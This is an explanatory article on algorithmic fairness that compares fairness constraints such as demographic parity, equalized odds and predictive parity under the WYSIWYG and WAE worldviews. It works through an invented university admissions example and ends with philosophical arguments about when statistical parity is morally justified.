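# Fairness Worldviews and the Case For and Against Group-Specific Classifiers

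## What are a Bayes-optimal classifier, a fairness constraint and a construct?

A classifier is a rule that turns what an institution knows about a person into a yes-or-no decision. Banks use classifiers to decide on loans, courts use them to sort defendants by risk, and universities can use them to choose among applicants. Most are statistical. An analyst fits a model to records of past cases, the model estimates how likely each new person is to repay, reoffend or graduate, and the institution acts on that estimate.

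Algorithmic fairness is the study of how such rules treat demographic groups, such as those defined by race or sex. Many of its disputes concern groups whose records differ. If records show that members of one group graduate less often, an accurate classifier will usually accept fewer of them. Some people think the difference is real, and others suspect that the records are distorted. Researchers have proposed mathematical conditions, called fairness constraints, for a classifier to satisfy. The choice among them depends partly on which view of the records one accepts, and so does the question of whether an institution may judge two groups by different rules when those rules predict better.

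### The most accurate rule

Suppose a university has 200 applicants, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. From an applicant's features x (grades, test scores and so on) and group a, it estimates the probability that the applicant will graduate within six years:

η(x, a) = P(Y = 1 | x, a)

In this invented example, Y = 1 means that the applicant graduates and Y = 0 means that the applicant does not. The estimated probabilities of graduating take four values. They are accurate for the recorded outcome, so in each group, 60% of the applicants with an estimate of 0.6 will graduate.

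| Probability of graduating | Applicants in A | Expected graduates in A | Applicants in B | Expected graduates in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 10 | 2 | 40 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 20 | 8 | 30 | 12 |
| 0.6 | 30 | 18 | 20 | 12 |
| 0.8 | 40 | 32 | 10 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 60 | 100 | 40 |

A group's base rate is the share of its members with the positive outcome, so the recorded base rates are 60% in A and 40% in B.

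Accepting an applicant is a mistake with probability 1 − η and rejecting them is a mistake with probability η, so accepting is less likely to be a mistake exactly when η is above 1/2. The decision about one applicant does not affect the others, so the university makes the fewest mistakes overall by applying this test to each applicant. This rule is usually called the Bayes-optimal classifier, and the textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, gives it as the rule that minimises error.

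With a cutoff of 0.5, the university accepts 70 applicants from A and 30 from B. It can expect 50 of the 70 and 20 of the 30 to graduate. It can also expect to reject 20 people in A and 50 in B who would not have graduated. The expected number of correct decisions is therefore 140 out of 200. No other rule based on the same information does better. Lowering the cutoff to admit the 50 applicants at 0.4, for example, would reduce the total to 130.

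The two kinds of mistake may not be equally bad. Let c_FP be the cost of accepting someone who will not graduate (a false positive) and c_FN the cost of rejecting someone who would (a false negative). Accepting has an expected cost of (1 − η) × c_FP and rejecting has an expected cost of η × c_FN, so accepting is cheaper when η exceeds

c = c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN)

With equal costs, the cutoff is again 1/2. If admitting an applicant who drops out costs the university three times as much as rejecting one who would have graduated, the cutoff rises to 0.75, and the university admits only 40 applicants from A and 10 from B. *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness* (Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general version that also assigns costs to correct decisions. For pretrial detention, *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies and Goel, 2018) derives a cutoff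 equal to the cost of detaining one person divided by the benefit of preventing one crime. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would detain anyone with a risk of 25% or more.

The Bayes-optimal rule is the best one only for a given population, set of features and recorded outcome, and an analyst with a finite sample has to approximate it. The derivation also assumes that the decision does not change the outcome. That is less plausible in admissions, because a rejected applicant may go to another university and may or may not graduate there. In a later revision of the same 2018 paper, Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues address this by giving each applicant two potential outcomes, one if admitted and one if rejected. The running example keeps the simpler assumption.

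### The construct and the observed label

A judge assessing a defendant's risk wants to know whether the person will commit another crime, but court and police records instead show whether the police arrested the person again. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, use a framework from Friedler and co-authors to distinguish the two. Reoffending is the construct, the quantity the decision should depend on, which usually can't be measured directly. Rearrest is the observed label, the recorded outcome used in its place. Yeom and Tschantz write Y′ for the construct and Y for the label.

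The gap between the two can be wide. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, cites FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending probably did reoffend. Such errors matter most for fairness when they affect one group more than another, which is called measurement bias. Suppose half of each of two groups reoffends, and police catch 80% of the reoffenders in one group and 60% in the other. If there are no wrongful arrests, the rearrest rates will be 40% and 30%, a difference that comes entirely from policing. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that analysts often try to limit measurement bias by predicting arrests for violent offences, which they believe are less prone to it than arrests for minor ones.

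At the university, the construct is success as a student and the label is graduation within six years. The base rates of 60% and 40% are rates of the label. Under the WYSIWYG worldview ("what you see is what you get"), records accurately reflect the construct, so the groups differ in success as much as they do in graduation. Under the WAE worldview ("we're all equal"), the groups do not differ in the construct, so the gap in graduation comes from biased observation. The table is compatible with either view. The cutoff of 0.5 is optimal for predicting graduation whichever is true, but it may not be optimal for predicting success.

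### Four fairness constraints

A fairness constraint usually requires some rate to be equal across groups. The four below all compare the decision, written Ŷ (1 for accept, 0 for reject), with group membership, and three of them also use the label. These are the relevant rates for the university's single cutoff:

| Result of the cutoff at 0.5 | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted, out of all applicants | 70 of 100 (70%) | 30 of 100 (30%) |
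| Accepted, out of those who would graduate (true positive rate) | 50 of 60 (83%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |
| Accepted, out of those who would not (false positive rate) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 10 of 60 (17%) |
| Would graduate, out of those accepted | 50 of 70 (71%) | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Would graduate, out of those rejected | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 70 (29%) |

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of positive decisions, so that P(Ŷ = 1) is the same in each group. The university fails this test because its acceptance rates differ by 40 percentage points. The constraint doesn't use the label, so errors in the label do not affect whether a classifier satisfies it. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, raise two objections. First, an institution could comply by choosing carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage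 of each. Second, when base rates differ, demographic parity forbids even perfect prediction. For example, a university that knew exactly who would graduate would accept 60 people from A and 40 from B.

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and his co-authors proposed instead, requires equal true positive rates, so that P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1) is the same in each group. Someone who would graduate should have the same chance of admission in A as in B. With the single cutoff, those chances are 83% and 50%. *Equalized odds*, from the same paper, also requires equal false positive rates, which at this university are 50% in A and 17% in B. A perfect predictor meets both constraints. In the courts, "positive" normally means high risk, so false positives harm the person being assessed, whereas in university admissions false negatives do.

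*Predictive parity* reverses the conditioning. It requires the outcome rate among people who receive the same decision to be the same across groups, so that P(Y = 1 | Ŷ) does not depend on group. Some authors, including Chouldechova, apply the name only to people with a positive prediction. The university narrowly fails this test, with outcome rates of 71% and 67% among those accepted from A and B. It fails even though its probabilities are accurate in both groups, a property called calibration. *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) explains that applying a single cutoff generally breaks predictive parity even when the scores are the true probabilities. Most of the people accepted from A have a probability of 0.8 (40 of 70), whereas most of those accepted from B have a probability of 0.6 (20 of 30). The cutoff hides this difference by putting both levels in one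 category.

The university thus fails all four constraints while holding every applicant to the same standard. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue from such cases against judging a rule by its error rates. Those rates average over people far above and far below the cutoff, so they depend on how the probabilities are distributed in each group as well as on the cutoff itself. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality. The argument holds only to the extent that the probabilities are accurate for the construct, the quality the university means to select for.

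### Why the constraints conflict

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported on COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. Among defendants in Broward County, Florida, who did not go on to reoffend, it found that black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk rating. The company behind COMPAS replied that its scores satisfied predictive parity. Chouldechova showed that the two findings belong together. For any classifier, with p for the base rate, PPV for the outcome rate among those with a positive prediction, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates,

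FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × TPR

If two groups have the same PPV and TPR but different base rates (p), their FPRs must differ, unless the classifier makes no false positive errors. In the Broward data, the recorded base rates were 51% for black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

In the university example, suppose the university still accepts the same 30 applicants from B but accepts 45 from A, of whom 30 will graduate. Two thirds of the accepted applicants in each group will then graduate, and half of each group's future graduates get in. But the university accepts 15 of the 40 applicants from A who won't graduate and 10 of the 60 from B, so the false positive rates are 37.5% and 17%.

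Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores before anyone applies a cutoff. They required calibration within each group, the same average score s₁ for positive cases in both groups, and the same average score s₀ for negative cases in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, p, so p × s₁ + (1 − p) × s₀ = p. Unless prediction is perfect (s₁ = 1 and s₀ = 0), only one value of p solves that equation, so the two groups must have the same base rate. At the university, the average score of future graduates is 0.67 in A and 0.50 in B.

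Demographic parity also conflicts with the other constraints. A group's acceptance rate is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both error rates match across groups and TPR is higher than FPR, as it is for any useful rule, the group with the higher base rate has a higher acceptance rate. Demographic parity conflicts with predictive parity because a group's base rate is the average of the outcome rates among its accepted and rejected members, weighted by the share of people in each set. If the acceptance rates and both outcome rates match across groups, the base rates match too. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) notes earlier proofs that every pair among demographic parity, equal error rates and calibration is incompatible in this way.

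How much this matters depends on the size of the gap and on how exact the equality has to be. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) describes experiments on 18 real datasets in which many models roughly satisfied several criteria at once when small disparities were allowed. This is consistent with an approximate version of the theorem that Kleinberg and his co-authors also proved. It shows that nearly satisfying all three conditions requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction, and some datasets come close enough for a given tolerance. Allowing small disparities doesn't help the university much, because its gap is 20 points. Its cutoff misses predictive parity by less than five points on either side, but it misses equal opportunity by 33. Another way to avoid the conflict is to apply the conditions to different objects. *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*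 (2026) cites work by Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar, who require the scores to be calibrated but only the decisions to have equal error rates, and who show when suitable scores exist.

### Three ways a rule can depend on group

A group-aware rule takes group membership as an input, and a group-blind rule does not. A group-blind rule can still treat groups differently when other features reveal a person's group. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) shows this for a trained algorithm that ends up with group-specific thresholds.

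An institution can make a group-aware rule in three ways:

- It can use different prediction models with one cutoff. The same grades may then lead to different estimates in A and B, but everyone whose estimate is above 0.5 gets in.
- It can use one prediction model with different cutoffs. The same grades lead to the same estimate, and the estimate an applicant needs depends on the applicant's group.
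- It can combine different models with different cutoffs.

Using different models for different groups is useful when the same features predict different outcomes in each group. In the Broward data, women with a COMPAS score of seven reoffended about as often as men with a score of five, according to Corbett-Davies and Goel. A model that leaves out sex therefore overstates women's risk, and one that includes it can correct the error.

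To minimize expected cost, a group-aware rule may need a different model for each group, but it never needs a different cutoff. In the derivation above, group entered only through the estimate η(x, a), and the cutoff c depended only on the costs of the two errors. Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017), in *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, prove this for pretrial detention. Without a fairness constraint, the best rule applies one threshold to everyone's estimated risk, and separate thresholds become optimal when the rule must also satisfy demographic parity or equal false positive rates. If the university lowered the cutoff for group B alone to admit its 30 applicants with a probability of 0.4, it would expect 134 correct decisions instead of 140. A single cutoff is still best when places are limited. With room for only 50 students, the university would admit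 the 40 applicants from A and the 10 from B who have a probability of 0.8.

The result assumes that a given mistake is equally harmful in either group. Corbett-Davies and Goel mention the possibility that detaining a black defendant does more social harm than detaining a white one, in which case both c and the best cutoff would vary by group. It also matters whether the cutoff applies to a risk score or to the probability of reoffending. A court that detained men with COMPAS scores of five or higher and women with scores of seven or higher would have two cutoffs on the score, but close to a single cutoff on the probability.

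## What do the competing worldviews assume, and which constraint does each support?

The university can compare its decisions with graduation records, but it has no record of how many applicants would have succeeded as students. To judge its decisions by success, it has to assume something about how graduation relates to success. In *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) argued that almost every method in algorithmic fairness depends on such an assumption, usually unstated. They formulated WYSIWYG and WAE and concluded that a rule designed for one of these worldviews can be unfair if the other is true. Yeom and Tschantz later used a simpler version of the framework to work out which fairness constraint goes with which worldview.

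### Constructs, observations and group skew

The 2016 framework has three spaces: a construct space, an observed space for whatever the institution can measure, and a decision space for the results. If an admissions office wants to select for grit, meaning perseverance towards a goal, then grit belongs to the construct space and a score on a self-report survey belongs to the observed space. In a 2021 revision, the three authors applied the same distinction to outcomes, which gives four spaces:

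| | Construct | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Features | Grit, intelligence | Survey answers, test scores |
| Decisions | How well the student will do at college | Grade average after the first year |

The constructs depend on what the institution currently thinks the decision should be about, so two universities with identical records can have different constructs.

Each space has a distance that measures how similar two people are for the purpose of the decision. Under WYSIWYG, measurement changes the distance between any two people by no more than a small amount, such as 0.01. Two applicants' test scores then differ about as much as their abilities do.

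Friedler and colleagues leave random measurement error to the usual statistical techniques. Their concern is measurement bias, which they call structural bias. They define it with a ratio called group skew:

group skew = change in the distances between groups / average change in the distances within groups

Suppose that average ability is 70 in group A and 60 in group B, and that a test measures A correctly but takes 10 points off everyone in B. The distance between the averages grows from 10 to 20, while distances within each group stay the same, so the skew is very high. The paper adds a little random noise to the data to avoid dividing by zero in such cases. A test that took 10 points off everybody would produce no skew, because the groups would keep their relative positions. As a real example of structural bias, the paper cites research showing that verbal questions on the SAT, an American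 admissions test, function differently for African-American test takers.

The same ratio can compare other pairs of spaces. Skew between observations and decisions is direct discrimination, and a process as a whole is non-discriminatory if there is little skew between constructs and decisions.

WAE assumes that all groups have almost the same distribution in the construct space, although individuals within a group may differ widely. The mathematics is the same if an institution merely chooses to treat the groups as equal. *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity* (2020) distinguishes equal innate potential from equal realised ability.

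WAE and WYSIWYG are not exact opposites, because WAE is a claim about the construct alone, while WYSIWYG is about how the construct relates to the observations. Both can be true when the records show no gap, and neither is true in the test example, where the groups really differ by 10 points and the test doubles the difference.

### Why one mechanism cannot serve both worldviews

In this framework, a mechanism is a rule that turns observations into decisions. An individual fairness mechanism gives similar decisions to people with similar observations. Its purpose is fairness, defined here as giving similar decisions to people who are close in the construct space. A group fairness mechanism gives every group nearly the same distribution of decisions, and its purpose is non-discrimination.

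Each mechanism achieves its purpose under one worldview. If WYSIWYG is true, measurement barely changes how similar two people are. An individual fairness mechanism barely changes it either, so people of similar ability get similar decisions. If WAE is true, the groups are alike in the construct space, and a group fairness mechanism makes them alike in the decision space, however badly measurement distorted their scores.

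In the test example, neither mechanism is fair. An applicant from B with an ability of 70 scores 60, so an individual fairness mechanism treats them like an applicant from A with an ability of 60. A group fairness mechanism overcorrects by giving both groups the same decisions overall, although average ability is 10 points higher in A. Some applicants from B are therefore chosen over more able applicants from A. Repairing the test would make the individual mechanism fair, but the group mechanism would still disadvantage A. If the groups had equal abilities and the test alone caused the gap, only the group mechanism would be non-discriminatory. Friedler and colleagues conclude that choosing a mechanism requires choosing a worldview.

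They prove that a yes-or-no rule cannot fully meet their definition of fairness even under WYSIWYG, because any cutoff separates some people who are almost identical. The guarantee for individuals therefore suits scores better than yes-or-no decisions such as admissions. The conflict between the two guarantees is also about goals, not only beliefs. Someone who accepts WYSIWYG but cares mainly about how groups fare learns little from a theorem about similar individuals.

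### How existing measures divide

In 2016 the authors also used the framework to sort earlier work. They placed individual fairness, as Dwork and co-authors had defined it, under WYSIWYG. That definition needs a correct measure of how similar two people are, and an institution can have one only if its observations reflect the construct. They placed measures that compare acceptance rates under WAE, including the American four-fifths rule, a guideline that checks whether one group's selection rate is at least 80% of another's.

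The 2021 revision treats assumptions about features and outcomes separately, which changes how equalized odds is classified. Equalized odds is a group measure, but it compares decisions with recorded outcomes and so assumes WYSIWYG for outcomes. A method can also combine the two worldviews. Many algorithms that aim for equal acceptance rates take the recorded features as they are, so they in effect assume WAE for outcomes and WYSIWYG for features. An algorithm by Joseph and co-authors also combines the worldviews. It tries to learn a separate relationship between measurements and ability for each group, so it evaluates individuals while allowing the same measurement to mean different things in different groups.

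Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich (2022), in *Fairness in Ranking*, applied the scheme to algorithms that rank people, such as job candidates. They assigned a method to WAE if it aimed for equal outcomes and assumed the data was untrustworthy, and to WYSIWYG if it aimed for equal treatment and assumed the data was trustworthy. Many methods fell between the two because they optimized fairness and usefulness together, and some had a setting that moves them gradually between the worldviews. This sorting infers a belief from a formula, which is risky because a university, for example, might equalize acceptance rates to diversify its student body without believing that its applicants are equally prepared. Friedler and colleagues accept that a worldview can be a strategic choice as well as a belief.

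### Disparity amplification

Yeom and Tschantz (2021), in *Avoiding Disparity Amplification under Different Worldviews*, keep a single standard of discrimination and vary only the worldview. The paper is a later version of *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, with new results on calibration and a fuller account of the argument's limits. They leave out the features and consider only the construct Y′, the label Y and the decision Ŷ. Formally, WAE means that Y′ is statistically independent of group, and WYSIWYG means that Y′ = Y for everyone. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) likewise treats WAE as independence between the target and the protected attribute.

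To measure gaps, Yeom and Tschantz use total variation distance. For a variable Y and groups A and B, it is

d = ½ × Σ |P(Y = y | A) − P(Y = y | B)|

where the sum runs over all possible values y. With only two values, the distance is simply the difference between the groups' rates. Graduation rates of 60% and 40% give ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2.

The output gap is the distance between the groups' decisions, and the construct gap is the distance between their values of the construct, Y′. A classifier exhibits disparity amplification if its output gap is larger than the construct gap. A perfect predictor of the construct has an output gap equal to the construct gap, so Yeom and Tschantz excuse a gap of that size as a consequence of accuracy, but not a larger one. An institution normally can't check for disparity amplification because it can't observe the construct, but the concept helps in choosing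 among the constraints it can check.

In their terms, a worldview motivates a constraint if two statements are true whenever the worldview is:

- Every classifier that satisfies the constraint avoids disparity amplification.
- Every perfect predictor of the construct satisfies the constraint.

A constraint that fails the first test is too weak to prevent this kind of discrimination, and one that fails the second is too strict to allow perfect accuracy.

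### Why WAE motivates demographic parity

Demographic parity passes the first test under any worldview because it makes the output gap zero, which cannot exceed the construct gap. It passes the second test if WAE is true. The construct then has the same distribution in both groups, so a perfect predictor, which copies the construct, satisfies demographic parity by giving both groups the same distribution of decisions. Under WAE, demographic parity is also the only way to avoid disparity amplification, because the construct gap is zero and any output gap would exceed it.

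If WAE is false, demographic parity still prevents disparity amplification, but it limits accuracy. Yeom and Tschantz measure accuracy on the construct as the average of the accuracy in each group, so that a classifier cannot score well by serving only the larger group. They prove that under demographic parity this average is at most

1 − ½ × construct gap

Suppose the university's gap of 0.2 is entirely real, so that 60% of A and 40% of B would succeed, and each group has 100 applicants. If the university accepts a share q of each group, it must misjudge at least |0.6 − q| of A and |0.4 − q| of B. These two shares add up to at least 0.2 for any q, so the average error is at least 0.1 and accuracy cannot exceed 90%, even if the university knows exactly who would succeed. It could accept 60 people from each group, but 20 of those from B would not succeed, so its accuracy would be 100% in A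 and 80% in B.

### Why WYSIWYG motivates equalized odds

Under WYSIWYG the label equals the construct, so the true and false positive rates describe errors on the construct itself. Under equalized odds both groups share the same TPR and FPR, so a group with base rate p has an acceptance rate of

p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR = FPR + p × (TPR − FPR)

The FPR term is the same for both groups and cancels when one acceptance rate is subtracted from the other, which leaves

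output gap = construct gap × |TPR − FPR|

Both rates lie between 0 and 1, so the output gap cannot be larger than the construct gap. Equalized odds therefore passes the first test. Yeom and Tschantz prove the same bound for outcomes with more than two values. Equalized odds also passes the second test, because a perfect predictor satisfies it.

The proof fails when the label is biased. Suppose half of each group would succeed, as WAE allows, but the recorded graduation rates are 60% for A and 40% for B. A classifier that predicted graduation perfectly would satisfy equalized odds while accepting 60% of A and 40% of B. The output gap would be 0.2 and the construct gap zero. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) describes a similar result from experiments with biased labels in a lending example, where only constraints that do not use the label, such as demographic parity, could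 control the bias.

Errors in the label risk amplifying a disparity when they make the gap between groups look larger than it is, but not all errors do this. If 50% of one group and 25% of another reoffend, and police catch 80% of reoffenders in both, the rearrest rates are 40% and 20%. WYSIWYG is false, but the recorded gap of 0.20 is smaller than the true gap of 0.25. A classifier that satisfies equalized odds on rearrest has an output gap of at most 0.20, so it does not amplify the disparity.

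Applying the result therefore requires a clear choice of construct. Dunkelau and Duong (2022), in *Towards Equalised Odds as Fairness Metric in Academic Performance Prediction*, recommend equalized odds for systems that identify students who may need help. They accept that grading can be biased, but conclude that WYSIWYG applies because a student's existing grades largely determine the final average. That follows if the final average is what matters, but not from their own description of the construct, which includes the grade a student should have received without discrimination. Yeom and Tschantz suspect bias in a similar record, graduation within six years, because some groups may include disproportionately many people who take longer but whom the university eventually considers successful.

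### Why predictive parity and calibration do not limit the gap

Under predictive parity, both groups have the same outcome rate u among accepted people and the same outcome rate v among rejected people. If a group's acceptance rate is q, its base rate is

v + q × (u − v)

Subtracting one group's base rate from the other's gives

base-rate gap = output gap × |u − v|

Since |u − v| is at most 1, the output gap is at least as large as the base-rate gap. Under WYSIWYG, predictive parity therefore guarantees an output gap at least as large as the construct gap, while equalized odds guarantees one no larger than the construct gap.

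Predictive parity also sets no upper limit below 1 on the difference between the groups' acceptance rates. Suppose the university accepts 99% of A and 1% of B, and that in both groups about 60.2% of those it accepts and 39.8% of those it rejects will graduate. The university satisfies predictive parity, and the overall graduation rates are still 60% for A and 40% for B, but its decisions reveal little about applicants beyond their group. Yeom and Tschantz prove that such a classifier exists for any base rates, provided that every outcome occurs in both groups, so predictive parity fails their first test under either worldview.

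The later version of the paper adds an analysis of calibration, which is more restrictive. If WYSIWYG is true and the scores are calibrated, the groups' average scores differ by exactly the construct gap. The university's average scores, for example, are 0.60 and 0.40. But the gap can grow when an institution turns scores into decisions. In one of the paper's examples, half of each group has the positive outcome. Everyone in one group has a score of 0.5, and nearly everyone in the other has a score very slightly above it. The scores are calibrated and almost equal, but a cutoff between them would accept nearly all of one group and nobody from the other. The university's cutoff has a milder effect, turning a gap of 0.2 in average scores into a gap of 0.4 in acceptance rates.

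### When only part of the gap is real

Yeom and Tschantz think that neither worldview is likely to be true in practice. They propose a family of worldviews between the two, in which a share α of the observed gap is real:

construct gap = α × observed gap

Here α lies between 0 and 1, and setting it to 0 gives WAE. WYSIWYG implies that α is 1, but α can be 1 even when WYSIWYG is false, because labels can show the right gap between groups while being wrong about many individuals.

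The matching constraint, the α-disparity test, requires the output gap to be no larger than α times the observed gap. It passes both of their tests almost by definition. If α is correct, the limit equals the construct gap, so a classifier that stays within it cannot amplify the disparity, and a perfect predictor meets it exactly. At the university, α = 0.5 would mean a construct gap of 0.1, so acceptance rates could differ by up to 10 percentage points. The test is demographic parity when α = 0, but when α = 1 it is weaker than equalized odds because it limits only the difference in acceptance rates and not the errors behind it.

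A wrong value of α can do harm in either direction. If the university sets it too low, at α′ instead of α, accuracy on the construct can be at most

1 − ½ × (α − α′) × observed gap

Accuracy is limited to 95% if the whole gap is real and the university assumes that half of it is, or if half is real and the university imposes demographic parity. If the university sets α too high, the test may allow disparity amplification. With a true value of 0.5 and an assumed value of 1, acceptance rates could differ by 20 points when the groups differ by only 10. The test does not require such a gap, so a university that overestimates α may still avoid amplification. Underestimating α always lowers the limit on accuracy, although this may not affect a classifier whose accuracy is well below the new limit anyway.

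Yeom and Tschantz say that α should be chosen through social research and public dialogue, but the model only allows values between 0 and 1, which rules out cases where measurement hides part of a real gap. In the example where police catch 80% of reoffenders in both groups, α would have to be 1.25. The distance also has no direction, so if half the observed gap is real, the equation allows a construct gap of 0.1 in favour of either A or B.

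### What the output gap misses

A classifier can avoid disparity amplification and still treat one group terribly. Yeom and Tschantz illustrate this with a rule based on XOR, which reverses the prediction for one group. Suppose groups A and B each have 100 applicants to a university, and half of each group would succeed there. The university accepts the 50 from A who would succeed but the 50 from B who would not, so it gets every decision about B wrong. Because both acceptance rates are 50%, there is no output gap, and the university satisfies demographic parity without amplifying any disparity.

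Disparity amplification can also occur when overall error rates are equal. If the university accepts everyone from A and nobody from B, it misjudges half of each group, but the output gap is 1 and the construct gap is 0. Avoiding either disparity amplification or unequal error rates therefore does not guarantee avoiding the other.

An output gap can also have the right size for the wrong reason. Suppose that 60% of A and 40% of B would succeed, and the university accepts 60% of A and 40% of B by lottery. The output gap equals the construct gap, so there is no disparity amplification, although the lottery ignores ability altogether. A second, stronger definition in the same paper deals with this case. For a yes-or-no construct, it allows an output gap no larger than

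construct gap × |P(accept | would succeed) − P(accept | would not succeed)|

If the groups are equally large, the lottery accepts 52% of the people who would succeed and 48% of those who would not. The allowed gap is 0.2 × 0.04 = 0.008, so the lottery fails. Demographic parity still prevents disparity amplification under this definition, and so does equalized odds if WYSIWYG is true.

Yeom and Tschantz do not claim that avoiding disparity amplification is sufficient or always necessary for fairness. They suggest that it may be fair to amplify a disparity that benefits an oppressed group when the aim is to correct historical wrongs. They regard a failed test as a reason to investigate the data, features and model. They deliberately offer no algorithm for removing the gap because they think that would treat the symptom rather than the cause.

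### When prediction is imperfect

The second test concerns perfect predictors, which no university has. With imperfect information, the most accurate rule can amplify a disparity even under WYSIWYG. The university's single cutoff is the best possible rule for predicting graduation, yet its output gap is 0.4, while the graduation gap is 0.2. The cutoff treats everyone with a probability of 0.6 as a future graduate and everyone with a probability of 0.4 as a future dropout. Group A has more applicants at 0.6 and group B has more at 0.4, so rounding these probabilities to 1 and 0 widens the gap. This rule would amplify the disparity for any α between 0 and 1.

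The cutoff also fails equalized odds, as accuracy-maximising threshold rules generally do when the groups' probabilities have different distributions. Yeom and Tschantz acknowledge this problem, citing Corbett-Davies and Goel. They describe a trade-off between equalized odds, which gives a stronger guarantee, and the α-disparity test with α = 1, which permits greater usefulness. At the university, even the weaker requirement has a cost. These are the most correct predictions of graduation it can expect among its 200 applicants:

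| Requirement | Output gap of the best rule | Expected correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None (single cutoff at 0.5) | 0.40 | 140 |
| α-disparity test with α = 1 | 0.20 | 136 |
| α-disparity test with α = 0.5 | 0.10 | 134 |
| Equalized odds | 0.07 | 133 |
| Demographic parity | 0 | 132 |

To bring the output gap down to 0.2, for example, the university could reject 10 applicants from A whose probability is 0.6 and accept 10 from B whose probability is 0.4. Each changed decision lowers the expected number of correct predictions by 0.2. To satisfy equalized odds, it could accept the 40 applicants from A at 0.8, the 30 from B at 0.6 or above, and about three from B at 0.4, chosen by lottery. Both rules hold applicants from A to a higher standard than those from B.

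If WYSIWYG is true, the 140 correct predictions are also correct about the construct, and each of the other rules makes more mistakes about who will succeed. Yeom and Tschantz argue that wanting a perfect predictor cannot justify an output gap larger than the construct gap. But minimizing mistakes with the available information can produce such a gap, as it does here. WYSIWYG therefore supports equalized odds only for someone who already objects to disparity amplification even when it results from making the most accurate decisions possible.

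Other authors draw different conclusions from WYSIWYG. Friedler and colleagues connect it with individual fairness. Reuben Binns, in a 2020 paper that Yeom and Tschantz discuss, connects it with calibration. He reasons that under calibration, no applicant would get a less favourable outcome than someone less qualified, as long as the scores describe qualifications accurately. All of these authors, however, connect WAE with equal rates of positive decisions.

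## Does the cause of a group difference settle which constraint is right?

A university might adopt WAE because it believes that its two groups of applicants are equally able and that the graduation records hide this. Or it might accept that group B is less well prepared on average, blame unequal schooling, and decide to treat the groups as equal anyway. Evidence could refute the belief, but the decision rests on a view about justice. Friedler and colleagues allow both readings of WAE. In *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi separate them and ask when either gives a moral reason for demographic parity.

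### Potential, ability and life's bias

Hertweck and her co-authors add an earlier stage, the potential space, to the framework. It contains people's innate potential, an idea they take from the philosopher John Rawls. Upbringing, schools, money and personal choices turn potential into realised ability, the construct in the original framework. Measurement then turns ability into records. "Life's bias" is their term for unequal conditions that turn equal potential into unequal ability, and it comes before measurement bias.

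WAE therefore has two versions, one about potential and one about ability. A university could accept both, one or neither. At least three histories could lie behind its recorded graduation rates of 60% and 40%:

| What happened | Equal potential | Equal ability |
|---|---|---|
| The records understate group B's success | Yes | Yes |
| Group B attended worse schools | Yes | No |
| The groups differed from birth | No | No |

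In the first case, demographic parity compensates for an error in the records. In the second, it lowers accuracy, so it needs a moral justification.

### A rule linking demographic parity to injustice

Hertweck and colleagues reconstruct from the work of Friedler and colleagues the simple rule that one should use demographic parity if and only if the groups have equal ability and measurement is biased. Taken literally, the rule gives the university no reason to compensate for bad schools. Its justification is also purely mathematical.

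For a moral justification, they turn to an example from Binns's *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (2020). A bank's records show that women repay loans less often than men. One possible reason is that clerks gave men more time to pay, which is measurement bias. Another is that women are more often single parents, which makes repayment harder and is a case of life's bias. If it is unfair for a woman to lose a loan because clerks were lenient towards men, which she isn't responsible for, it seems equally unfair for her to lose one because of social conditions she didn't choose.

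But not every difference that arises during people's lives is unjust. Luck egalitarians object to inequalities for which people are not responsible, and so accept those that result from free choices. Rawls also accepts some inequalities that come from talent, if social class doesn't influence them and the institutions that produce them give the least advantaged the best prospects. Some philosophers see no injustice in parents reading to their children, even if the custom is more common in some cultures and leads to differences in ability. Hertweck and her co-authors therefore propose a narrower rule, that demographic parity should be used if and only if the groups have equal potential and the differences in their predictive features, such as grades, come from injustice or mismeasurement.

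### Two counterexamples

Both counterexamples assume accurate measurement, so they test the part of the rule about injustice. One concerns a congenital disorder that is very painful and greatly shortens life. Without pollution, all children would be equally at risk. Pollution during pregnancy raises the risk, and discrimination has left mothers in the green group too poor to move away from chemical factories, so green children develop the disorder more often than orange children. An expensive prenatal therapy cures the disorder but causes a migraine about once a month. A perfectly accurate test shows which children need it.

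Suppose 3% of green children and 1% of orange children would have the disorder. The groups have equal potential and injustice causes the difference, so the rule requires equal rates of treatment. To equalise treatment, doctors would have to leave some green children ill or treat some healthy orange children, giving them migraines. Each departure from the test's results would harm someone and help nobody. Hertweck and her co-authors conclude that no individual has even a weak claim against using the test. Their argument doesn't depend on utilitarianism, because nobody has to lose for someone else to gain. It refutes the claim that equal potential and unjust conditions are enough to require demographic parity.

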